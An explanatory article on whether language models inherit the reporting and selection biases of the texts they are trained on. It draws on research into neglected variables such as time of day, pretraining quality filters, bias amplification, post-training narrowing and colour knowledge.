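# Whether AI systems trained on domain texts inherit the systematic biases of those texts

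## What it means to inherit a bias from texts

The levels of many substances in human blood rise and fall over the day. In *Impact of Daily Rhythms and Postprandial Responses on the Plasma Metabolome*, Suchak, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed blood taken every two hours from 24 healthy young volunteers. They found a daily rhythm in about 62% of the substances measured in the women and about 70% in the men. Yet 59 of the 100 published studies of such substances that they sampled included no information about what time of day the blood was drawn.

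Much of what AI systems can tell a researcher or a patient comes from writing of this kind. If the writing leaves out the hour, a system may leave it out too, make the omission worse, or make up for it from other texts. The same question arises in any field whose written record over-reports some factors and neglects others, and researchers have studied it in fields as different as chemistry and political news.

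Domain text is the writing of one field or milieu, such as chemistry papers, clinical literature or partisan news. A corpus is the collection of texts, or of records drawn from texts, on which developers train a model. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and write. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a broad corpus. Post-training then uses instructions, ratings or rewards to shape how the model behaves. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 270 datasets, treats the data for the two stages separately. Anyone tracing a bias has to do the same, since a model could pick up an omission from papers during pretraining or from raters who liked short answers during post-training.

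### From the world to the page

People choose what to try or observe based on habit, cost and what worked last time, so the facts available to a corpus are skewed before anyone writes them down. Selection bias is the distortion that arises because people try, publish or collect only some cases. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, retell a story about Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from earlier times in the database were famous ones. Each entry may have been accurate, but the choice of whom to include led to a false conclusion.

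Someone who tries something and writes about it never records everything. Reporting bias is the gap between how often something occurs and how often people write it down. Gordon and Van Durme measured it with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Writers mentioned somebody's eyes about 390 times as often as somebody's spleen, although nearly everyone has both. Counting words is a crude way to count events, since one notorious murder can fill thousands of pages, but no refinement of the count would bring murders and blinks close to their true proportions.

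Why do people write this way? Part of the answer comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxim of quantity tells speakers to be as informative as the occasion needs and no more. Readers know that people breathe, so nobody tells them. The other part is interest: people write about what they find interesting, however rare it is. From these two motives Gordon and Van Durme drew five hypotheses, which they illustrated with examples and left for others to test:

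- The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They write "a blue pencil" and leave the yellow ones alone.
- People report what they value even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire gives the number of homes lost and skips the chipmunks.
- Trivial facts go unreported even when they are unusual, like a scratch on the left arm.
- The bias varies with the genre. Sports pages over-report sport.
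- Some knowledge hardly ever gets stated at all, for example that a solid object cannot be in two places at once.

The hypothesis about genre matters most for domain text because it implies that each field will have its own omissions. In the life sciences, one of these appears to be the time of day of an experiment. Nelson, Bumgarner and colleagues (2022), in *Time of day as a critical variable in biology*, reviewed 1,000 highly cited papers from ten branches of the life sciences and found that only 6.1% gave enough detail about time of day for another laboratory to repeat the work. This figure probably overstates the neglect, because some of the papers dealt with protein structures or cells in a dish, where time of day may not matter. Almost none of the cancer papers gave any timing, and Nelson and colleagues assumed that the injections took place in the daytime. Other readers presumably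 assume the same, which may be why researchers rarely report it.

A neglected variable is a factor like this, which affects outcomes but which people rarely mention when writing about them. How much the neglect matters depends on the case. Most of the daily rhythms that Suchak and colleagues found were small, and many results would hold even if researchers chose the hour carelessly. But Nelson and colleagues describe an early experiment on mice with leukaemia in which the same dose of a cancer drug did little harm when given by day and killed the animals when given at night.

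Publication adds a second round of selection, since failed attempts tend to go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that systems which learn from the published record inherit its bias towards success. Published texts also frame events, giving more weight to one side of what they report. Every race has a winner and usually several losers, yet in Gordon and Van Durme's counts "won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race". All of these reports could be true, since the writers described the same races from the winner's side.

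This step is unusually easy to isolate in genetics, because some experiments measure nearly all human genes at once. Researchers' habits then have little influence on which genes they test, and any narrowing has to come afterwards. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, gathered 148 such studies of gene activity, which together had found changes in 18,295 genes. The studies' titles and abstracts mentioned 161. Which genes were mentioned is more informative than how many, since no abstract has room for thousands. They were mostly genes that other scientists had already studied heavily, and this held even when Richardson and colleagues counted a single randomly chosen gene per abstract. The full lists of results were available in public databases. Training a model on the abstracts would therefore give it a different picture of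 genetics than training it on the databases, though both draw on the same experiments.

### From the page to the corpus

A developer can only collect texts that are digital and accessible. Articles behind a paywall may be left out, and Suchak and colleagues, who had to sample from open-access papers, warn that open-access journals differ from others in impact, authorship and rigour. Text from the open web is skewed too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus used to train OpenAI's early model GPT-2. It consists of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted up. One per cent of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with British and American news outlets at the top. This is also selection bias, but it comes from how the texts were collected rather than from what scientists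 tried or chose to report.

The last step is the quality filter, which developers use to automatically remove spam, menus and boilerplate from web text. Many filters score a text by how closely it resembles texts chosen as examples of good quality. The filter that OpenAI described for its model GPT-3 was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-approved pages from random web pages, and it gave high scores to texts that resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher.

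Where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher, the average score was only one point higher, and all the social factors together accounted for about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Accuracy made no detectable difference to the quality filter's scores, which were similar for news from reliable and unreliable outlets.

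The pattern extends beyond the filter used for GPT-3 in 2020. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites to see whose pages ten different filters would remove. A set of simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, covering things like length and repetition, removed 16% of pages from counsellors' sites and 42% from jewellery designers' sites. Removal rates varied less between world regions, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Among pages that scored badly as English, Lucy and colleagues found many product lists whose original content had probably been pictures. Filtering therefore tends to lose what people show in pictures rather than write down.

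Newer filters try to grade educational value, but their scores evidently depend on style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information unchanged. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7% of the pages went from a failing score to a passing one. The model may have altered some content, but the average score rose under all three filters they tried and in all 26 subject areas they examined with one of them.

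These filters could remove a particular variable even though none of them targets it. Suppose people who mention the time of day an experiment was run do so mostly in laboratory blogs and forum posts, written in the first person and in a style unlike an encyclopedia's. A filter with the preferences above would then make the variable rarer in the corpus than it was on the web.

### The world, the texts and the output

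Saying that a model has inherited a bias means comparing what happens in the world, what the texts contain, and what the model outputs. The comparison needs a ground truth about the world, a measurement that does not come from the texts under study. This is easy to get wrong. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a study of how language models describe colours, points out that an earlier study took its supposed ground truth from word pairs in Wikipedia, which themselves suffer from reporting bias.

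Here is an example with invented numbers. Workshop tests show that damp causes 40% of a certain glue's failures. The repair manuals list damp as the cause of 10% and dirty surfaces as the cause of the rest. Developers train a model on the manuals, and someone asks it to explain a large number of failures.

If the model blames damp in 10% of cases, as the manuals do, when the true figure is 40%, it has inherited their bias. A figure of 3% would amplify the bias, 25% would partly correct it, and 40% would fully correct it. A figure of 60% would be an error in the opposite direction, which the manuals cannot explain. The comparison can be expressed as one number by subtracting the model's figure from the true figure, then dividing by the true figure minus the manuals' figure. Inheritance gives (40 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 1, full correction gives 0, and the amplified answer gives 37/30, or about 1.2.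 Where the texts match the true figure, the divisor is zero and there is no bias to inherit.

Real models have fallen on both sides of 1. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) report in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that earlier studies of the typical colours of objects had repeatedly found that small models amplify reporting bias, while very large ones seem to overcome some of it. A model could do better than a count of its texts because the texts also contain traces of what people leave unsaid. Someone who complains that both legs hurt implies that people have two, and someone who says she crashed her car "but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes usually hurt people. Gordon and Van Durme proposed collecting common-sense knowledge from such sentences.

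Someone who sees only a skewed output cannot tell whether the skew came from the texts, post-training or the wording of the question. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether five older models assigned a higher probability to likely events than to unlikely ones, using pairs such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. The models' scores depended on how plausible the event was, but also on surface features of the sentence, and they were rather inconsistent when synonyms replaced the words. A change of phrasing can therefore shift a model's output even when the corpus stays the same.

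A system can seem to correct a bias in its texts when the difference has another cause. In web text, mentions of murder outnumber mentions of breathing by about four to one. Knext, an older program for extracting knowledge from text, gathered general claims about what people may do, and in these, breathing outnumbered murder by more than two to one. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the difference at least partly to a rule that made Knext discard any claim about murder that lacked a victim. The two counts also came from different collections of text.

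Sometimes the skew is correct. Suppose a model answers that motorcycles crash about three times as often as cars. That was true per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, when there was one crash for every 122,209 miles by motorcycle and one for every 387,562 miles by car. A motorcyclist might suspect a prejudice picked up from lurid news stories, but the model could have learned the answer from accurate official statistics. Cars had over 40 times as many crashes in total, so an answer that treated the two vehicles as equal would have been wrong by either measure.

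The texts are often the hardest of the three to obtain. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origin of pretraining data as "often complex, layered, and opaque". An outsider who wants to know how often the manuals blame damp may be unable to find out which manuals the developers used.

### What a model does not raise and what it does not know

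Suppose a student asks a model how to plan a blood study, and the reply covers needles, storage and sample size but not the time of day. The student then asks whether the time of day affects the results, and the model explains daily rhythms correctly and in detail. The first reply is an unprompted answer, which shows what the model brings up by itself. The second shows prompted knowledge, which is what the model can say when asked about the variable directly. Because this model can explain the variable but doesn't raise it, more facts would not obviously help. A model that also failed the second question would have a different defect, which more facts might fix.

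A domain corpus can contain a full account of a variable in one place and thousands of methods sections that omit it. For example, scientists have documented the effect of time of day on blood very well in papers devoted to it, but Suchak and colleagues complain that other studies seldom use this knowledge in their design. This matters in practice because a student who has never heard of daily rhythms will not think to ask about them.

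The natural measure for unprompted answers is the mention rate, the share of a model's answers, or of the relevant texts, that bring up a given variable. A low rate counts as neglect only if the variable would have made a difference to the person asking. Gordon and Van Durme note that when we hear "John is a person," it is more useful to infer that he probably has a job than that he has skin cells. Similarly, a planning guide that listed every influence on human blood would be useless.

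A factor can also affect a model's answer without appearing in it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for such factors by setting aside any that a model cites in its responses and testing whether the rest change its decisions. When a model never mentions an applicant's background, counting mentions can't show whether the background affects its decisions.

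## How training carries the frequencies of texts into answers

Pretraining repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Models actually use tokens, which can be parts of words, but the argument is the same.) The training program compares these probabilities with the word the writer used, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable, without checking whether the text is true.

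### Why the best predictor copies its corpus

For each word, the model incurs a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is zero if q was 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. Now take all the places in a corpus where the same opening occurs, and let p(w) be the share of them in which the word w comes next. The average penalty over these places is the cross-entropy:

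H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(w) log p(w) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The part without q is the entropy of the corpus, which training cannot change. It measures how unpredictable the next word is even to someone who knows all the frequencies. The part with q is the divergence between corpus and model. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 and so Σ p log (q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0. It equals zero only when q(w) = p(w) for every word. A model therefore gets the lowest possible penalty when its probabilities match the frequencies of the corpus in each context.

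The repair manuals from the earlier example attribute 10% of glue failures to damp, but the true figure is 40%. A model that also uses 10% has an average penalty of 0.469 bits per answer (using logarithms to base 2). A model that uses the true figure has a penalty of 0.795 bits, so training on the manuals would move it away from that figure. A model that uses 3% also does worse than the one that matches the manuals, with a penalty of 0.545 bits. Next-word training by itself therefore favours reproducing the manuals' bias over correcting or amplifying it.

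A model can learn a pattern caused by a variable that no report records. Suppose researchers give a drug to mice in 1,000 experiments, 800 by day and 200 by night. The drug harms the mice in 10% of the daytime experiments and 60% of the night ones, but no report gives the hour. However, 100 of the night reports and 20 of the daytime ones mention a dim red lamp, which lets people see in a dark animal room. A model trained on these reports will learn that harm occurs in 52% of the reports that mention a lamp (62 of 120) and 16% of those that don't (138 of 880).

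The model has learned part of the effect, since it will correctly predict more harm when a report mentions a lamp. But these reports don't show whether the night or the lamp does the damage, because they could be exactly the same if red light harmed mice and the hour made no difference. The model will also leave the hour out of any report it writes, because none of these reports include it.

Other texts could supply the missing information. Suppose a handbook in the same corpus states that people use red lamps in 50% of night experiments and 2.5% of daytime ones. Since 12% of the reports mention a lamp, 20% of the experiments took place at night (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.12). Further algebra recovers the harm rates of 60% and 10%, provided the lamp itself is harmless and reports always mention it. The corpus would then contain the answer, but a model can predict the next word of a typical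 report very well without stating it.

The derivation describes an ideal model with unlimited capacity and training. Real models have to generalise, because most openings longer than a few words occur only once, and they might generalise towards the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, measured against every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was about 49%.

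The advantage of truth was therefore modest, and it depended on the errors having no pattern. Smaller models did not prefer the truth even when the errors were random. The exception among consistent errors was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the correct version with 56%. Krestnikov suspected that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not. Consistent errors are probably the relevant case for domain texts, since scientists who all leave out the same variable do not make random errors that cancel out.

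### When the likeliest answer always wins

A trained model produces probabilities, which a program then turns into an answer. Suppose 60% of the texts on some question favour answer A and 40% favour B, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. A program that draws answers in proportion to their probabilities will output A 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely answer will output A every time.

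Picking the most likely answer is often sensible. If A is right in 60% of cases, B is right in the other 40%, and nothing distinguishes one case from another, always answering A is right 60% of the time. Choosing between A and B at random in those proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But always answering A also removes B from the answers entirely. A factor that 10% of texts mention could disappear in the same way.

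Many systems operate between these extremes, using a setting called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A split of 60/40 stays the same at T = 1 but becomes 69/31 at T = 0.5, 88/12 at T = 0.2 and 98/2 at T = 0.1. Details in some questions that favor the less common answer can reduce this effect. If one question in twenty contains a clue that raises B to 90%, a program that picks the likeliest answer will choose B there and A in the other nineteen, giving 95/5 overall.

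*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), the classic demonstration of amplification, studied a system that labelled the activity in a photograph, the person doing it and the objects involved. In the training photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. On new photographs, which should have had about the same mix, the system labelled only 16% of the cooks as men. The system scored combinations of labels and output the highest-scoring one, so the link between women and cooking could determine the gender label when the picture left the cook's gender unclear.

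Cooking showed more amplification than most activities. Across 212 activities, the average skew towards the already favoured gender grew by 5 percentage points, and fewer than half showed any amplification. In a second dataset, which paired people with 66 kinds of object, the average growth was 3.6 points. Activities and objects with a larger skew in the training data tended to show more growth. Men did 88% of the tuning of instruments and engines in the training data and all of it in the system's output. Zhao and colleagues did not compare picking the top-scoring label with drawing labels in proportion to their probabilities, so their figures do not show how much of the growth came from picking the top score and how much from errors in the probabilities.

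The researchers showed that much of the amplification was avoidable. They added a constraint that kept the gender ratio for each activity within 5 points of the ratio in the training data, then adjusted the model's scores over the whole test set until the predicted labels came close to meeting it. This cut the average amplification by about 40% for activities and 47% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the constraint aimed to match the ratios in the training data, so even a perfect result would have kept the skew inherited from the photographs.

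### Counting the corpus, then testing the model

If training carries frequencies into models, a model should do better on whatever its corpus mentions more often. Researchers could test this once developers began to release corpora along with models. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus, then gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on it. After seeing two worked examples, the model answered 36% of multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. It answered 88% of addition questions correctly, with a gap of 17 points.

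The rare numbers in this test were below 100 and still appeared millions of times in the corpus, so the model had seen them often. However, frequent numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easier to multiply, which could explain some of the gap. After seeing eight examples, the model showed almost no gap when converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents increased from 10 to 10,000. People who could read the relevant passage did best on the rarest questions, so rare facts were not harder in themselves.

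Kandpal and colleagues then retrained a smaller model after deleting every document they had linked to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many linked documents and hardly changed on those that had few. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, although the document counts were rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. They also found that document counts from five corpora ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a developer who adds another general corpus may just add more of what the model already has.

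Because retraining is expensive, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate how training data affects a model's answers without retraining it. They worked with BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks in sentences, and diagrammed how facts, wording and word counts might affect the answers. They then compared closely matched cases that differed in whether a word was the one that appeared most often with the subject. Being that word raised its chance of being the model's answer by an estimated 18.5 percentage points in the base version of BERT. Having appeared in exactly the same sentence in the corpus raised it by only about 3 points.

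In some of the test sentences, the word that usually appears with the subject was the wrong answer. For example, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". The estimates are valid only if the diagram includes everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which nobody can verify. They are also for small models that are now old.

Later research has found the same link in newer and much larger models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to topics with fewer than 50. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 by checking its title, authors and other details against online catalogues. For 16 of the models, an S-shaped curve based on the number of parameters and the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation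 in scores. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in publications added about 0.08 to the score. Within Meta's Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.22. Smith and colleagues used publication counts as a proxy for the models' training data, which they did not count.

The effect also appears in models' internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined whether models represent relations such as "capital of" linearly, so that a single linear formula maps each country to its capital. Whether they did was strongly linked to how often the two terms co-occurred in the corpus, at every phase of pretraining. Word frequency also helps predict which corpus will produce the best test results. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared the word frequencies of three corpora with those of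 eight benchmarks. Models scored higher when their training corpus matched the benchmark more closely, and the closeness of the match ranked the corpora correctly on all eight.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the best current models still depend on frequency. It distinguished facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first gave each model the passage leading up to the fact, counting the fact as stored if the model could supply the missing piece. They then asked about the fact directly, without the passage, in several wordings and in both directions.

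GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions, a forecast that now looks far too pessimistic. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without step-by-step reasoning, it could recall 85% of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63% of those from unpopular ones. Frequency now affects what a model can retrieve far more than what it has stored, so a model may have stored information about a neglected variable without mentioning it in an answer.

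Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) address neglect even more directly in *Blind Men and the Elephant* by examining what happens when texts disagree. They searched web pages that a quality filter had rejected and collected 1,094 questions on which reliable sources give different answers. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. The best of 32 models gave both accounts for 52% of the questions and only one account for nearly all the rest.

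When more pages supported the common account, a model was more likely to be able to state the fact at all. When more pages supported the rarer account, it was more likely to give both, by about 15 percentage points for each standard deviation. Pan and colleagues counted pages in a public corpus rather than in each model's own training data, so these are associations. Larger models did better but still often left out one account. As the Qwen3.5 family grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the share of answers that gave both accounts rose from 2% to 32%, while the share that gave only one rose from 17% to 59%.

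### Where context outweighs counts

The derivation concerns frequencies in context, and a model that uses context well will depend less on how common a word is overall. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) measured the correlation between how rare words are and how improbable they are in sentences according to the Pythia family of language models. The correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.61 and was lower for larger models. Larger models thus depended less on overall word frequency, but this could simply mean that they matched the corpus's frequencies in each context more closely.

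A skill can also carry over to words the model has had little practice with. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) trained a model to recognise metaphorical verbs and then tested it on verbs it had not seen in that training. Its score fell from 0.82 to 0.67 (guessing would give 0.50), but it did no better on verbs that were frequent in the pretraining corpus than on rarer ones. The model must have learned something about metaphor that did not depend on the verb.

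Rare material may even be useful out of proportion to its frequency. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found a positive association between discovery and facts that occur exactly once in the training data. These findings are mildly encouraging for a neglected variable, because a model that has learned from other fields that time of day can matter might apply this to a field whose papers never mention it. But recognising a metaphor when asked is easier than raising an unmentioned factor unasked, and none of these studies tested whether models can raise such factors.

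### What post-training adds

Post-training could in principle weaken the link, for instance by teaching a model how common a disease really is. It could also strengthen the link, because it often makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. They had each copy answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

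The version trained to reason step by step kept 38% of the original model's variety, and the version trained to answer directly kept 34%. Nearly all of the reasoning version's loss came in the first stage, when it learned to imitate worked solutions written by only two other models. The direct version had learned from more varied sources and lost less at that stage, but it lost more in the next, which used pairs of better and worse answers. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from automatic rewards kept 93%.

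The loss of variety in the answers was easy to miss because the models gave much the same answer in different words, and their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so. Some of the narrowing was an improvement because the models dropped wrong answers, but on a test of following instructions, more than 80% of it remained among the correct answers.

There is reason to expect that the surviving answers are the ones most common in the corpus, though none of this proves it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which human raters tended to prefer answers to which the original model already assigned high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. The paper explains that training on such ratings can preserve a bias towards conventional answers, however many ratings developers collect. In its own experiments,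 however, fine-tuning on examples did not always narrow the range of answers, and could leave them too uniform or too varied depending on the model and the dataset.

Making a model larger does not seem to prevent narrowing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked original and post-trained models of several sizes to write stories. The post-trained models wrote much less varied stories than the originals, and in most comparisons larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

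In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage of training is responsible for a finished model's biases. They paired each of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, with each of two instruction sets for post-training, and trained all four combinations three times. Then they measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. In the anchoring test, the model chose how much of a budget to allocate, either with or without first being asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score was the difference between its answers.

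Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028 on a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no separation, so even the grouping by pretraining was loose. The same pattern appeared in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that outside developers had trained.

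OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their corpora, so the effect of pretraining here can't be attributed to the texts alone. Itzhak and colleagues also used a post-training method that adds a limited set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which may have limited how much the instructions could change the model. Three biases that they examined closely were weak or absent before post-training and became strong only after it. Pretraining seems to have influenced the direction of these biases, while post-training made them strong enough to notice. Testing only the pretrained model could therefore miss a bias that users will encounter, and a researcher who sees only the finished model could attribute the bias to the wrong stage.

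### Reasoning and reading before answering

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps most with facts that are rare in the training texts. When Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 20 points more of the rare facts it had stored and 11 points more of the popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. Reasoning-trained models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. Reasoning thus seems mainly to help models recall what they have already learned from the corpus.

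Reasoning helps less reliably when texts disagree. In Pan and colleagues' test, it raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In some cases, a model gave both accounts without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and left out the other. Reasoning can therefore amplify a majority view as well as correct it. When Karouzos and colleagues prevented the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from writing out its steps, accuracy fell on hard tasks but answers did not regain their variety, which suggests that the written reasoning is not what makes answers uniform.

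In both the rare-fact test and the test of conflicting accounts, the question named the subject to look for. A model that recalls an obscure birthplace after some reasoning has shown that it can recall a fact when asked about it. The tests did not measure whether the same reasoning would lead it to mention the time of day, without being asked about it, when someone wants help with a blood study.

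A system can also look up sources when it receives a question. Kandpal and colleagues gave their models three paragraphs from Wikipedia, chosen by a keyword search, and accuracy improved at every frequency level. The improvement was largest for rare facts, which were no longer at a disadvantage. The search still worked slightly better for facts that appeared in more documents.

When a system looks things up, the frequencies in what it reads replace those in its training corpus. This clearly helps with a birthplace, because one good page is enough. For a variable that a field neglects, the pages may have the same gap as the corpus. Only 6.1% of the papers that Nelson and colleagues reviewed gave enough detail about the time of day. A system that read three of those papers at random would find none with enough detail 83% of the time, and a system that read ten would find none 53% of the time.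 A search for "time of day" would bring up the specialised literature, but only someone who already suspected that the time of day mattered would run that search.

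## Everyday facts that writers leave unsaid: colours and image captions

Most people know what colour bananas are, so writers rarely mention it unless the banana is green. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more common than "yellow banana". Colour is a convenient test of whether AI systems inherit the biases of their texts, because the colour mentioned most often can differ from the one people usually see.

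### Colour in small models

*The World of an Octopus* used human ratings as its ground truth. Crowdworkers read the names of 521 common objects and rated how often each object comes in each of 11 colours. The researchers excluded anyone who did not rate spinach as more than half green, then converted the remaining ratings into shares and averaged them. By these ratings, 198 of the objects have one typical colour, like carrots, 208 have a few, like apples, and 115 can be almost any colour, like cars. The researchers did not measure the objects' actual colours, but people's beliefs about everyday objects are probably close enough to the truth.

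The researchers then counted how often a colour word preceded each object's name in the books. Colour words preceded 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour. Writers mentioned colour less often when readers could easily guess it. The colour mentioned most often was the typical one for only 44% of objects with one typical colour.

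Fourteen models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, all trained only on text, completed sentences such as "Most bananas are". On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the best models' answers for single-colour objects had a correlation of 63 with the word counts from Google's books and 40 with people's ratings. The counts had a correlation of about 38.5 with the ratings, so these models were about as good a guide to colour as the counts were. This is roughly what we would expect if the models had inherited the bias of their texts. Their correlation with their own training texts may have been higher than 63, since they were not trained on Google's books.

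The study also reported some amplification. On average, the models' answers for single-colour objects agreed with people about 5 points less than the books did, but the best version of RoBERTa agreed with people somewhat more than the books did.

Training on pictures as well as text recovered some of the colour information that the texts left out. The researchers tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from pictures paired with captions. Because CLIP does not write text, they trained a small network on 311 objects to predict colours from each model's internal representation of an object's name. The network's predictions had a correlation with human judgements of 64 using CLIP, 55 using RoBERTa and 54 using GPT-2. The researchers took their results as support for the view that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

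### Colour in larger models

Liu and colleagues challenged that view a year later with much larger models, also trained only on text. They asked each model for the usual colour of each of the same 521 objects. Given five worked examples, the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM answered correctly for more than 80% of the single-colour objects, compared with 43% for the best small model. Of ten PaLM mistakes that Liu and colleagues discussed, only one was clear (red picnic baskets), and the others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was built.

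The correlations for all 521 objects are less one-sided:

| Model and size | Worked examples | Correlation with people | Correlation with books |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | none | 35 | 62 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | five | 53 | 62 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | none | 46 | 66 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | five | 66 | 60 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | none | 43 | 65 |
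| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | five | 62 | 56 |

Without examples, even the largest models gave answers that were closer to the books than to people. An example about another object does not give the colour of bananas, but it makes clear that the question is about ordinary ones. The large models evidently had the information already but used it only when given examples. Size mattered too, because the smallest PaLM's answers were still closer to the books with the same five examples.

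Liu and colleagues suggested two ways a model could learn typical colours from texts that rarely state them. Longer passages may describe an object's usual colour even when short phrases do not, and large models may have learned what "most" implies. Both ideas fit the earlier result that the best predictor copies the frequencies of its corpus in each context. Writers who begin a sentence with "most bananas are" probably continue with "yellow" far more often than "green", however many green bananas they mention elsewhere. If so, a model can identify typical colours more accurately than counts of phrases like "green banana" would suggest, while still only copying its corpus. Nobody has confirmed this for GPT-3 or PaLM, since Liu and colleagues counted phrases in books and Wikipedia and did not examine the corpora used for training.

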